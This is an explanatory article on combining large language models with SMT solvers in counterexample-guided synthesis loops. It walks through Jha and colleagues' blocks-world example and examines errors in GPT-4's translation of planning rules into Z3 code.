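# Susmit Jha on combining large language models with SMT solvers for synthesis

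## Synthesis by proposing and checking, before and after language models

In 2023 the computer scientist Susmit Jha, then at the research institute SRI International, and several co-authors proposed a way to get correct plans from a large language model, a neural network trained on text to continue or answer a prompt. The model writes a plan, and a logic solver checks it against the rules of the task. If the solver finds an error, the error goes into the prompt and the model tries again, until a plan passes. This design predates large language models and comes from program synthesis, where solvers had done both the proposing and the checking since 2006.

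*Dehallucinating Large Language Models Using Formal Methods Guided Iterative Prompting* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023), a four-page paper with Susmit Jha as first author, presented the method at an IEEE conference on assured autonomy in June. A longer preprint, *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023), followed in September and describes the June paper as a work-in-progress report. Its first author is a different person, Sumit Kumar Jha of Florida International University. The same seven authors presented the September paper at MILCOM, a military communications conference, at the end of October under the title *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Using Large Language Models and Satisfiability Solving* (2023). The proposal is their joint work, though Susmit Jha is the one who had worked on the underlying theory. He was a technical director at SRI before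 joining DARPA, the US military's research agency, as a program manager in August 2025, according to DARPA's profile *Susmit Jha*.

### Specifications and counterexamples

Synthesis means automatically producing a program or plan from a specification, which is a statement of what the program or plan must achieve. The specification has to be formal so that a machine can check whether a candidate meets it. Seshia (2016), in *Formal Inductive Synthesis*, uses the example of a function f(x, y) that returns the larger of two integers. The specification requires only that f(x, y) be at least x, be at least y, and equal one of the two, which leaves open how to compute f.

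An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether logical formulas about numbers, functions and similar objects can all be true together. If they can, it returns values that make them true. To check a candidate, one asks the solver for a counterexample, which is an input on which the candidate breaks the specification. For the candidate f(x, y) = x, the solver can return x = 0 and y = 1, where the function gives 0 but the larger number is 1. If the solver establishes that no counterexample exists, the candidate is correct on every input. Jha and his co-authors used the Z3 solver.

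The test domain is the blocks world, a standard puzzle in automated planning. Labelled blocks stand on a table, some on top of others, and one hand that holds one block at a time must restack them into a goal arrangement. A plan is a list of moves. Checking a plan takes a single pass through the list. The plan is wrong if, for example, it picks up a block that has another on top or ends in the wrong arrangement. Finding a correct plan is harder because it requires searching a great many possible lists.

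### Learning from counterexamples

The loop that joins proposing to checking is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced it in 2006 in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*. In their system, the programmer writes a sketch, which is a program with holes in the difficult places, and a slow but readable program that serves as the specification. One of their examples picks out the rightmost 0 in a word of bits. The specification goes through the bits one at a time. The sketch is a single expression, `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, and the synthesizer fills the two holes with 0 and 1.

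Filling the holes means finding a setting c, a string of k bits, with which the sketch S agrees with the specification P on every input x of m bits:

∃c ∈ {0,1}ᵏ ∀x ∈ {0,1}ᵐ : P(x) = S(x, c)

The requirement that c work on every input makes this hard, so Solar-Lezama and colleagues avoid handling all inputs at once. They start with one random input and use a first solver to find a c that works on that input alone. A second solver then looks for any input on which the completed sketch and the specification differ. If it finds one, they add it to the list of inputs, and the first solver looks for a c that works on the whole list. The loop ends when the second solver finds no disagreement. It also ends if the first solver can find no c, which means that the sketch itself is faulty.

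The loop must end, since there are only 2ᵐ inputs to add, and in the experiments it ended long before adding them all. A sketch for counting the 1s in a 16-bit word had 173 unknown bits and 65,536 possible inputs, and the loop completed it in 21 rounds. Across the benchmarks, the number of rounds grew roughly with the number of unknown bits and depended little on the number of possible inputs.

These were all finite problems. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, asked what happens when the candidates never run out, and they illustrate the question with a rectangle. The target program takes a pair of integers (x, y) and outputs 1 if both lie between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner, meaning the part of the loop that proposes candidates, may put forward any rectangle

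α₁ ≤ x ≤ β₁ and α₂ ≤ y ≤ β₂

and has to discover the four limits. Suppose that every candidate contains the origin, as in Seshia's lecture version of the example, and that the checker always returns the counterexample nearest to the origin, measured by x² + y². A learner that gives up as little ground as possible each time then goes through these rounds:

| Round | The candidate outputs 1 for | Counterexample |
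|---|---|---|
| 1 | every point | (0, 2) |
| 2 | y ≤ 1 | (0, −2) |
| 3 | −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 | (2, 0) |
| 4 | −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and x ≤ 1 | (−2, 0) |
| 5 | −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | none |

Four errors are enough to pick one rectangle out of infinitely many, but these four are helpful ones. The point (0, 2), for example, lies directly above the origin, so a rectangle around the origin can exclude it only by lowering its top edge. The point (5, 1) would be less helpful. The learner could exclude it by moving the right edge in to 4, which does no harm, or by lowering the top edge to 0, which cuts off points that belong inside. Seshia warns in his lecture that arbitrary counterexamples may not work for arbitrary learners.

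Jha and Seshia proved that a checker that always returns the smallest counterexample does not make more programs learnable than one that returns any counterexample. A well-designed learner can find the smallest counterexample using either checker. It takes the points of its current candidate in order of size and submits, for each, a candidate that contains only that point. The point in the first candidate to fail is the smallest counterexample. This may take very many extra rounds, but the theorem concerns only what a learner can eventually find, so it is not an argument against informative feedback in practice.

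### Oracles, and what the theory guarantees

CEGIS belongs to a wider family, oracle-guided inductive synthesis or OGIS, which Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, set out in full; the journal *Acta Informatica* published the work in 2017. They start from a set E of all possible examples, where an example is one behaviour, such as an input together with its output. A concept is a subset of E, so the theory treats a program as the set of its behaviours and ignores how someone wrote it. The concept class C is the set of candidates. The specification Φ is the set of correct candidates, which gives

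Φ ⊆ C ⊆ 2ᴱ

with 2ᴱ standing for all subsets of E. In the rectangle problem E contains all integer points, C all rectangles, and Φ just one of them. A planning problem usually has many correct solutions, and Φ is then larger.

The learner has no direct access to Φ and can only query an oracle. An oracle interface O ⊆ Q × R lists which types of query in Q go with which types of response in R. The learner may request a positive example, meaning a behaviour that some correct candidate has, or query whether a given example is positive. CEGIS combines requests for positive examples with a counterexample query, in which the learner submits a candidate and the oracle either returns a behaviour that shows it to be wrong or reports that it has found none. Finding none is weaker than proving the candidate correct, and Jha and Seshia define a separate correctness query for oracles that always produce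 a counterexample when the candidate is wrong. A full verifier answers this correctness query by either accepting the candidate or showing where it breaks the specification.

All of this assumes that the oracle is sound, meaning that it responds correctly to every query. Jha and Seshia do not formalize soundness, which they treat as a side issue for their theorems. The assumption is mild for a reliable solver working from a correct specification, but much stronger if something fallible has written the formulas that the solver checks.

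An oracle can supply correct outputs for given inputs instead of verifying programs. Susmit Jha, Sumit Gulwani, Sanjit Seshia and Ashish Tiwari used such an oracle in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010), for cases where a full specification is missing or impractical to check against, such as malware with scrambled code that an analyst can run but not understand. Their method assembles short programs without loops from a given set of components. An SMT solver proposes a program that reproduces all the input-output pairs seen so far. It then looks for a second program that also reproduces them, along with a new input on which the two programs disagree. The oracle, which can be the scrambled program itself, supplies the correct output for that input, and this rules out at least one of the two. When the solver finds that no such second program exists, a single correctness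 check is enough. Seshia gives the example of clearing the rightmost run of 1s in a word, so that 10110 becomes 10000. The obvious program needs two loops, while a synthesized one can use just four operations. In 2020 the International Conference on Software Engineering gave the paper its ten-year award for influence.

How long such a loop runs depends on the concept class. If the class is finite, the loop always ends, provided that each answer rules out at least one remaining candidate. If the class is infinite, it may never end. A finite class can still be slow, and Jha and Seshia show that the number of examples needed in the worst case is at least the teaching dimension of the class. This quantity comes from machine learning theory. It is the number of labelled examples that a perfectly helpful teacher needs in order to single out the hardest concept in the class:

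TD(C) = max over c in C of ( min over τ in T(c) of |τ| )

Here T(c) contains every sequence of examples that fits c and no other concept in C. Six examples are enough to identify a box in the plane: two opposite corners, labelled as inside, and one point just beyond each of the four sides, labelled as outside. A counterexample oracle cannot identify a concept with fewer examples than the ideal teacher. In bad cases the teaching dimension is one less than the number of candidates, and the loop may have to eliminate them almost one by one. The bound applies to complete specifications, which have a single correct answer. A planning problem that accepts many plans may need fewer examples.

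These theorems also require every new candidate to include all the positive examples so far and exclude all the counterexamples. A solver used as the learner meets this requirement automatically, because the old examples are part of the formula it has to satisfy. Its candidates can still be obviously wrong. In Seshia's run of the maximum problem, the learner first proposes x, which fails at (0, 1), then y, which fails at (1, 0), and then the constant 1, which is right on both recorded inputs but fails at (0, 0). The learner only has to avoid repeating known mistakes to reach the fourth candidate, "if x ≤ y then y, else x", which passes.

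### A language model as the learner

In their 2023 work, Jha and colleagues kept this loop and replaced the learner. In the September paper, a language model proposes the plans and an SMT solver verifies them. The terminology is inconsistent only in one sentence of the diagram's caption, where the model is called "the learning oracle" but the verification engine is also given the role of oracle. The body of the paper follows the older theory, in which the learner proposes and the oracle answers, so the model is the learner and the verifier is the oracle.

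Jha and colleagues give several reasons for the exchange. Solvers that search for a solution scale poorly, whereas checking a finished plan is fast. Language models accept a problem in ordinary English, while a solver needs an expert to write the formulas. The models' output is also regular enough for a program to read, which the authors tentatively attribute to the computer code in the training data. Finally, a counterexample can go straight into the prompt, and prompts were getting longer, so they could hold more past errors. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, could take about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

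Replacing the solver with a language model preserves only part of the theory. A sound verifier still ensures that the final plan is correct, but termination depends on the learner and is no longer guaranteed, because a language model can ignore a counterexample in its prompt. It can propose a rejected plan again, or a new plan with the same fault, so a round may not eliminate any candidates, even when their number is finite. Jha and colleagues expect the counterexamples to steer the model away from wrong answers and eventually to a right one. This is a theorem when the learner is a solver and the set of candidates is finite, but for a language model it is a hypothesis that only experiments can support.

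## Running the loop on a planning problem

Jha and colleagues tried the method on blocks-world problems and printed one in full, with the failed plan, the feedback and the corrected plan. The example shows how the loop works and how much information the model can get from a single piece of feedback.

### The steps of the loop

Each run starts with a prompt that gives the terms for describing an arrangement (a block can be on another block, on the table or in the hand), the permitted actions, the starting arrangement and the goal. Jha and colleagues also include two solved problems for the model to generalise from. In one, the goal is to turn a tower of six blocks upside down, so that b1 is at the bottom instead of the top. The printed 20-step solution is invalid. It takes the tower apart correctly, but step 12 puts b6 on b5 and step 13 picks up b5 with b6 on top of it, which the rules forbid.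 Steps 15, 17 and 19 repeat the error. A valid rebuild would start by putting b2 on b1. The starting description also wrongly lists all six blocks as clear (with nothing on top of them), when only the top one is. The method is meant for people who describe their problems in ordinary English, but the printed problems are in a formal notation from planning research, with lines such as `(on b1 b6)`.

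The model gets no instruction beyond the solved problems and the later feedback. Jha and colleagues chose not to fine-tune it, or train it further on planning problems. They argue that it is often unclear how large a training set a domain needs, that repeated fine-tuning is impractical, and that fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to learn from its prompt, which the loop depends on. The drawback is that the model carries nothing over from one problem to the next. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) instead fine-tunes a model using feedback from a program that validates plans.

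The model writes its plan as numbered steps between the lines START-PLAN and END-PLAN, so a program can extract the plan and pass it to Z3. Specifying the format can greatly affect the success rate. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had language models infer regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings, from labelled examples and counterexamples. In one comparison, adding the required syntax and answer format to the prompt raised the success rate on the easiest patterns from 14% to 71%.

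Z3 then checks the plan against logical rules, which a language model has translated from English. Checking a 12-step plan takes only 12 steps, but searching for one might mean considering far more possibilities. Six blocks allow 72 actions: 6 pick-ups, 6 put-downs, and 30 each of stacking and unstacking, one for every ordered pair of blocks. This gives 72¹², or about 2 × 10²², sequences of 12 actions.

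That figure exaggerates the difficulty of a problem this small. Six blocks have only 4,051 possible arrangements, and a program can quickly search them all if it searches arrangements instead of lists of actions. Ten blocks have almost 59 million arrangements, so the advantage of checking over searching grows with the size of the problem.

If the plan fails, feedback goes into the prompt and the model tries again. Jha and colleagues describe two kinds of feedback. The first repeats the failed plan with a statement that it is not valid. The second is more informative. It gives an invalid prefix, which is the plan's opening steps through the first illegal one, with a statement that no plan starting this way can be correct. The loop continues until a plan passes. Jha and colleagues mention no limit on the number of rounds, although their results charts stop at ten.

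The length of the prompt limits how many past errors it can hold, but a 12-step plan takes up only roughly 100 tokens, so GPT-4's prompt had room for a few hundred failed plans. A later experiment suggests that far fewer are enough. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested a similar loop, in which programs check schedules that a language model proposes. On calendar problems, accuracy rose as the prompt included more past failures, but the gains became marginal beyond ten.

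### A six-block example

The printed problem, BW-rand-6, starts with block b4 on b1 and b1 on b6. Block b2 is on b3, and b5 stands alone. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b5 on b3 and b6 on b4.

In the standard blocks world, *pick-up* takes a clear block from the table and *unstack* takes a clear block off another block. Both require an empty hand. *Put-down* places the held block on the table, and *stack* places it on a clear block. The rows below follow the corrected plan. A block listed on its own is on the table.

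| Step | Failed plan | Corrected plan | Hand | Arrangement after the corrected plan's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | empty | b4 on b1 on b6; b2 on b3; b5 |
| 1 | unstack b4 b1 | unstack b4 b1 | b4 | b1 on b6; b2 on b3; b5 |
| 2 | put-down b4 | put-down b4 | empty | b1 on b6; b2 on b3; b4; b5 |
| 3 | unstack b1 b6 | unstack b1 b6 | b1 | b2 on b3; b4; b5; b6 |
| 4 | put-down b1 | put-down b1 | empty | b2 on b3; b1; b4; b5; b6 |
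| 5 | **pick-up b2** | unstack b2 b3 | b2 | b1; b3; b4; b5; b6 |
| 6 | stack b2 b3 | put-down b2 | empty | b1; b2; b3; b4; b5; b6 |
| 7 | pick-up b1 | pick-up b5 | b5 | b1; b2; b3; b4; b6 |
| 8 | stack b1 b2 | stack b5 b3 | empty | b5 on b3; b1; b2; b4; b6 |
| 9 | pick-up b5 | pick-up b6 | b6 | b5 on b3; b1; b2; b4 |
| 10 | stack b5 b3 | stack b6 b4 | empty | b5 on b3; b6 on b4; b1; b2 |
| 11 | pick-up b6 | pick-up b1 | b1 | b5 on b3; b6 on b4; b2 |
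| 12 | stack b6 b4 | stack b1 b2 | empty | b5 on b3; b6 on b4; b1 on b2 |

The two plans are the same for four steps, after which b2 is still on b3. The fifth step of the failed plan is to pick up b2, which is illegal because b2 is not on the table. Z3 returned the first five steps as an invalid prefix, and the new prompt included the sentence "Any plan with the following prefix is not correct". The model's next plan unstacked b2 from b3 and put it down, which left all six blocks separately on the table. Three pick-ups, each followed by a stack, then completed the goal, and the plan passed.

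The failed plan had a second fault, which was not in the feedback. Step 6 puts b2 back on b3, so b3 has no room for b5 at step 10. If the model had changed only "pick-up b2" to "unstack b2 b3", the plan would have failed again at step 10 and the loop would have needed another round. Instead, the model rewrote the rest of the plan and removed both faults. One exchange is not enough to tell whether the prefix led to this rewrite or whether a second attempt without feedback would have worked equally well.

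The corrected plan is also longer than necessary, since it puts b1 on the table at step 4 and picks it up again at step 11. If b2 comes off b3 first, b1 can go straight from b6 to b2, and the plan takes ten steps. No plan can be shorter, because five blocks have to move and each takes one step to lift and one to set down. Z3 accepts the longer plan because the specification requires only legal steps and the right final arrangement.

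### How much each kind of feedback rules out

A bare rejection rules out one plan. The invalid prefix fixes the first five steps and leaves the other seven open, so among 12-step lists it rules out

72⁷ ≈ 10¹³

or about ten trillion. This is a large number, but it is still only one in 72⁵, or one in 1.9 billion, of all 12-step lists. Even several hundred prefixes of this length would rule out less than one list in a million. Elimination alone therefore gets almost nowhere with either kind of feedback, and the model has to generalise from the error.

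The reason for the failure rules out far more plans than the prefix does. Any plan that begins with "pick-up b2" is wrong for the same reason, and there are 72¹¹ (about 3 × 10²⁰) such plans of 12 steps. The prefix rules out none of them, since it begins with "unstack b4 b1". A learner that took the prefix literally could repeat the mistake at a different step in the next round. A language model may infer the rule that step 5 broke, but the feedback does not name it.

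There is also no invalid prefix to report when every step of a plan is legal but the blocks end up in the wrong arrangement. Any arrangement of blocks can be turned into any other, so further steps could still reach the goal. The feedback is then only a rejection unless it names the part of the goal that the plan missed.

Jha and colleagues did not publish separate results for the two kinds of feedback, but later experiments on other tasks favour the more informative kind. In the calendar tests by Gundawar and colleagues, accuracy was consistently lower when the feedback said only that the proposed time did not work than when it listed all the errors. Naming only the first error worked about as well as the full list, which is encouraging for invalid prefixes because they also identify only the first error.

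Liu and colleagues compared single counterexamples with clustered ones that each stand for many strings. For example, `S[0-9]#run` stands for S2#run, S8#run and eight others. On 21 patterns of medium difficulty, with one run each, clustering raised the success rate from 48% to 86%. An invalid prefix likewise stands for a class of wrong plans, but a cluster also shows what its strings have in common.

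In some tasks, a bare rejection gives the model too little information to choose the right kind of correction. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier-guided loop to write access-control policies, which determine who may do what with which data. A model told only that its policy failed may loosen one that already permits too much. The system therefore adds whether to tighten or loosen the policy, along with a specific request that the policy handles wrongly. Of 100 tasks, the model solved about 85 in a single attempt, 94 in the loop with the verifier's ordinary messages, and all 100 with the fuller feedback, so the feedback mattered only for the harder tasks.

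### Why the loop may not end

If the learner were a solver, the guarantee for finite sets of candidates would cover a problem like BW-rand-6. Every solvable six-block problem has a plan of at most 24 steps, because moving every block to the table and then rebuilding takes at most four steps per block. Limiting plans to that length makes the number of possible plans finite, so the loop would have to end with either a correct plan or a proof that there is none.

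A language model does not provide this guarantee, because its next plan may contradict counterexamples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues observed such contradictions in their pattern tests. They added an inner loop that checks each proposal against the stored examples before it counts as the model's answer. If the proposal contradicts an example, the loop asks the model again, up to a fixed number of times. Removing this loop lowered success at medium difficulty from 86% to 67% on the simpler of their two pattern languages, but made little or no difference on the richer one.

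Models also repeat themselves. Gundawar and colleagues removed duplicates from the list of past failures in the prompt, and accuracy fell, so the model must have proposed some plans more than once. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) reports a similar problem in a loop for editing drawings written as code, where the model sometimes left the code unchanged despite the feedback.

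For the blocks world, Jha and colleagues printed the one exchange and charted the number of trials for each problem, but did not print logs of the other runs. In such a log, the possible failures would look different from one another:

| Failure | What the log would show | What would catch it before Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a plan | The same steps as in an earlier round, perhaps alternating with another plan | A comparison with all past plans |
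| The model keeps an invalid opening | The same five opening steps with a new ending | A comparison with the stored prefixes |
| The model makes the same mistake elsewhere | A new invalid prefix that again ends with picking up a stacked block | Nothing that only compares plans |
| The answer contains no usable plan | A missing END-PLAN line or an unknown action | A format check |

Classical learners have such filters built in. *Efficient Synthesis of Symbolic Distributed Protocols by Sketching* (2024) describes a learner that discards every candidate certain to show an earlier counterexample, because running the verifier is often slow. Checking a blocks-world plan is quick, so a filter would save hardly any time there. It would mainly help detect when the model is stuck, so that the prompt can be changed. The system by Vatsa and colleagues does this by telling the model when its attempts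 are repeating.

Another option is to remove rejected choices from the prompt. In travel-planning tests, Gundawar and colleagues deleted hotels that the checkers had ruled out. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21% to 36% but barely helped a smaller model (12.2% to 12.7%). However, no filter can make a model produce a correct plan, and a loop that discards repeats can run forever.

Only a cap on the number of rounds guarantees that the loop stops. Gundawar and colleagues stopped at 10 rounds in their main tests. Vatsa and colleagues allow 20 attempts by default, after which their system returns no policy and reports how many checks still fail. *ConVer* (2026), a system for verifying software, reports the result as inconclusive after up to ten rounds. "Inconclusive" is the right word, because reaching the cap shows only that the model has not found a solution. A solver that runs out of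 candidates has shown that no solution exists, which a language model cannot do.

*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) restores a weaker guarantee by assuming that each attempt by the model has a fixed probability δ of advancing to the next stage of a four-stage process. The process then finishes with probability 1, after an average of 4/δ attempts, which is 8 if δ is 0.5 and 80 if δ is 0.05. The theorem does not apply to the problematic case, in which the model keeps returning the same failed plan, because the model then has no chance of advancing.

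None of this weakens the guarantee for a plan that passes, because that guarantee comes only from the verifier. It does require the verifier to check the whole plan, as Z3 does. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a loop that uses random tests instead, where passing means only that no sampled test failed.

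## The rules given to the solver, and what a passed check guarantees

In the abstract of the September paper, Jha and colleagues promise "provably correct solutions" for non-experts, who describe their problem in natural language while a language model writes the solver's queries. The solutions are therefore proved correct only relative to rules that a language model wrote. If those rules are wrong, Z3 can approve a bad plan even when it works correctly. The paper's appendices contain both the English rules and the code GPT-4 made from them, so readers can compare the two.

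### From English to Z3 code

Z3 has no built-in knowledge of blocks, so the encoding first defines a state of the world. For each block, a state records whether it is on the table, whether it is in the hand and whether it is clear. For each pair of blocks, it records whether the first is stacked on the second. It also records whether the hand is free.

An action is then a relation between two states, s1 before it and s2 after it. The English rule for pick-up requires that in s1 the block is clear, on the table and not in the hand, and that in s2 it is in the hand, off the table and not clear. All other blocks must stay as they were, and no block may change which block it is stacked on. Jha and colleagues gave GPT-4 this rule with the declarations and asked for Z3 code in Python. They did the same for the other three actions.

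The line about the other blocks is necessary because a solver allows any change that the rules don't exclude. Without it, Z3 could accept a step in which picking up b2 also moves b5. Planning researchers call such a rule a frame condition. The paper's English description already contains frame conditions and names s1 and s2, so it reads more like logic written in words than a non-expert's description of a puzzle.

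The listings for pick-up and put-down ask Z3 whether any states fit the rules. Extended to a whole plan of actions a₁ to aₙ, the same kind of check is

∃ s₀, …, sₙ : I(s₀) ∧ R(a₁, s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(aₙ, sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ G(sₙ)

where I describes the starting arrangement, G is the goal, and R(a, s, s′) holds if the rules allow action a to turn state s into state s′. Jha and colleagues do not print the query for a whole plan, so this is a reconstruction. Everything the user cares about has to be in I, R and G.

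### Three actions that the printed code rules out

GPT-4 translated most of the conditions on the moved block correctly. The errors are in the frame conditions. In the table, same(x) stands for three equations that require block x to keep its values for table, hand and clear.

| Action | Frame condition in the printed code | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up | `ForAll([x], same(x), patterns=[x != the_block])` | Every block stays the same, including the one the hand picks up |
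| put-down | `ForAll([x], And(x != block, same(x)))` | No block is the one the hand puts down |
| unstack | `Implies(x != block1, same(x))` and `Implies(x != block2, same(x))`, each for all x | Every block stays the same, including the two involved |
| stack | `Implies(And(x != block1, x != block2), same(x))`, for all x | Every block except the two involved stays the same |

In pick-up, the exception for the moved block is wrongly written as a pattern. A pattern in Z3 is a hint about when to apply a rule and doesn't limit which values the rule covers. The rule therefore requires the block to be on the table in s2 because it was there in s1, while another line requires it to be off the table, so no pair of states satisfies both. Z3 may also reject an inequality as a pattern, in which case the code stops with an error.

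The rule for put-down should use `Implies` instead of `And`. The rule has to hold for every x, but when x is the block itself, `x != block` is false, so `And` makes the whole rule false.

GPT-4's unstack code has two rules that would each be too strict even alone. The first freezes every block except the upper one, and the second freezes every block except the lower one, so together they freeze both. But the upper block must stop being clear if it moves to the hand, which contradicts the freeze. The code also has a case in which the upper block goes straight to the table. That case is possible only if the upper block was already on the table while stacked on the lower one, and the lower block already counted as clear. No proper arrangement meets these conditions.

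Only stack has the right exception. In its answer for stack, GPT-4 also corrected an extra argument in the authors' declaration for the free hand.

All of this comes from reading the printed code, and the code that Jha and colleagues ran probably differed. The second step of both plans for BW-rand-6 is a put-down, which the printed rules forbid in every state, yet Z3 accepted it in the published run and found the first error at step 5. Jha and colleagues report no check of the translation, so it is unclear who found and repaired these faults, or whether the working code had others.

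### Faults in the English

Other faults were already in the English, and GPT-4 translated them faithfully. Comparing the code with the text would not reveal them.

The pick-up rule does not require the hand to be free. With the frame condition repaired, the hand could pick up b1 and then b5 while still holding b1. Neither the pick-up rule nor the put-down rule specifies whether the hand is free afterwards, so Z3 can assign whichever value makes the next step legal.

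The rule for stack has one case for a block in the hand and another for a block on the table. The second case, which the standard action lacks, makes "stack b5 b3" legal without a pick-up. A plan with half its steps missing could therefore pass the check.

The rule about which blocks rest on which has a less obvious gap. After "stack block1 block2", it preserves the relation between x and y only if x is not block1 and y is not block2. This exempts every pair with block1 on top or block2 underneath, when only one pair should change. Suppose all the blocks are on the table and the goal is to have b1 on b2. The one-step plan "stack b1 b6" puts b1 on the wrong block, but the rules don't determine whether b1 is also on b2 afterwards. Z3 looks for any states that satisfy the rules, so it can find one with b1 on b2, and the wrong plan passes. Replacing "and" with "or" in the condition would close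 the gap.

The description of the starting arrangement can be wrong too. The sample problem wrongly lists every block in the tower as clear. If Z3 received that description, a repaired unstack rule would let the hand lift b5 with four blocks still above it. Planning notation also treats any fact missing from the list as false, whereas a solver can make it either true or false. The code therefore has to state that b2 is not on the table, or Z3 may set that fact to true and allow the illegal pick-up in BW-rand-6.

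### Rules that are too strict or too loose

If the rules are too strict, the solver rejects good plans. The user sees that nothing passes, but the same thing would happen if the language model could not plan. The feedback also steers the model away from correct answers, because it adds to the prompt the false statement that no correct plan starts with certain legal steps.

Rules that are too loose let bad plans pass the check. The loop then stops and returns such a plan as verified, with no sign of a problem. Loose rules are therefore more dangerous than overly strict ones, although GPT-4's errors in the frame conditions made the rules too strict.

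Depending on how the query is phrased, the same faulty line can make the checker reject or accept every plan that uses a forbidden action. A checker could instead have Z3 search for a run of the plan that misses the goal, and accept the plan if Z3 finds none. Contradictory rules allow no runs at all, so every plan that uses a forbidden action would pass.

A few inexpensive tests would catch most of these faults:

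| Test | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Ask Z3 whether each action has at least one possible before and after state | Contradictory rules |
| Check plans known to be good | Rules that are too strict |
| Check plans known to be bad, each breaking a different rule | Rules that are too loose |
| Ask Z3 whether one action in one state can lead to two different states | Missing or weak frame conditions |
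| Compare the rules with an independent simulator | Both kinds of fault, on the cases covered |

The printed pick-up code already ends with the first test. It prints the states that Z3 finds, or "No solution found" if there are none. The printed rules would produce "No solution found" unless the code stops with an error first. The simulator comparison could cover every case for six blocks. There are 4,051 arrangements with an empty hand and 3,006 with a block in the hand, so trying all 72 actions in each gives about half a million cases.

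Researchers test program specifications in a similar way. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that turns the condition on a program's output into runnable code, which must accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. In its example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for writing verified programs, has an example of the opposite fault, a specification that is too strict. In one task, a model required a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list. A test in which the two were equal, which the task allows, exposed the mistake.

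### How often models translate correctly

Language models usually get the syntax of a formal language right, but they get the meaning right much less often. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) covers 38 studies and reports this pattern for PDDL, the planning notation that Jha and colleagues use in their prompts. On one benchmark, 96.1% of the generated problem descriptions were syntactically valid, but only 24.8% of GPT-4o's had the intended meaning. The best model with extra training on the task reached 34.2%. None of the studies got the rate of errors in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks.

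The gap between parsing and being correct is also large for TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. In *TLA+-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications that parsed in 87% of cases but were correct in only 16%. For GPT-5, the figures were 89% and 4%. Across the three leading models, correctness fell from 25% on basic specifications to 2% on harder ones. Newer, stronger models probably make fewer errors, but the fact that a specification parses is still weak evidence that the translation is correct.

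Results are better for short, separate requirements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested translation into a logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Models had perfect or near-perfect scores on 11 of 15 requirements. But on one requirement they consistently misused implication and contradicted the original text, and on another they consistently failed to represent who was allowed to do what. The study recommends human review for both types of error. Scores rose when a model had three or five attempts and only one had to be correct, but a user benefits from extra attempts only if something can identify the correct one.

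Many of the errors come from mistranslating small words. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one example, GPT-4o dropped the condition that something must eventually happen, and in another it read "unless" as a simple negation. GPT-4 made a similar error in its blocks-world code, where it mistranslated "all other blocks" three times.

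*LTLGuard* (2026) improved small models' translations by restricting the models to valid syntax and showing them relevant examples. On ambiguous requirements, the output still sometimes differed from the expected formula. One benchmark item was not comprehensible English, so no translator could have recovered its meaning. A solver cannot choose between different readings of the source text, so someone has to make that choice.

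Verification tools can also report success when there is little to verify. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another group's pipeline, in which the model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples. Of the accepted samples, 94.7% had no condition on the output, so the verifier had established properties such as that the program ends, but nothing general about its results. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to the separate specification. The other 98.1% were not all empty, because a condition can be meaningful without that reference. Vempaty and colleagues require the reference in their own pipeline, but 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified samples on two benchmarks still failed hidden tests.

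### What a stated property covers

Jha and colleagues concede that a "complete specification is infeasible" and expect specifications to be partial. A partial specification may leave room for several good plans, as when Z3 accepts a 12-step plan where ten steps would do, or it may omit something that matters, such as the fact that a block is too heavy for the hand to lift. The theory excludes the second kind of omission by definition, but in practice the solver receives only formulas, which don't show whether something was left out on purpose or by mistake.

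A much larger project proved a property that is narrow but useful. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that call these libraries. They show that, within a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

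The proofs cover all of those inputs, while testing can only sample them. They do not cover larger inputs, other processors, or library functions that the test programs never call. They also do not establish that a library computes the right result, except where a test program contains an assertion about it. Otherwise, a library that always returned the wrong answer could satisfy the property, as long as it did not crash.

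The project also avoided the step that went wrong in the blocks-world code. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, the specifications were converted automatically from tests that developers had already written as code. Claude wrote the proofs, about 180 million lines in total. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof, but it cannot reject a faulty specification in the same way. This approach works where a suitable test exists and the property is as general as "does not crash". Someone who knows the task still has to supply a rule such as "pick up only with an empty hand".

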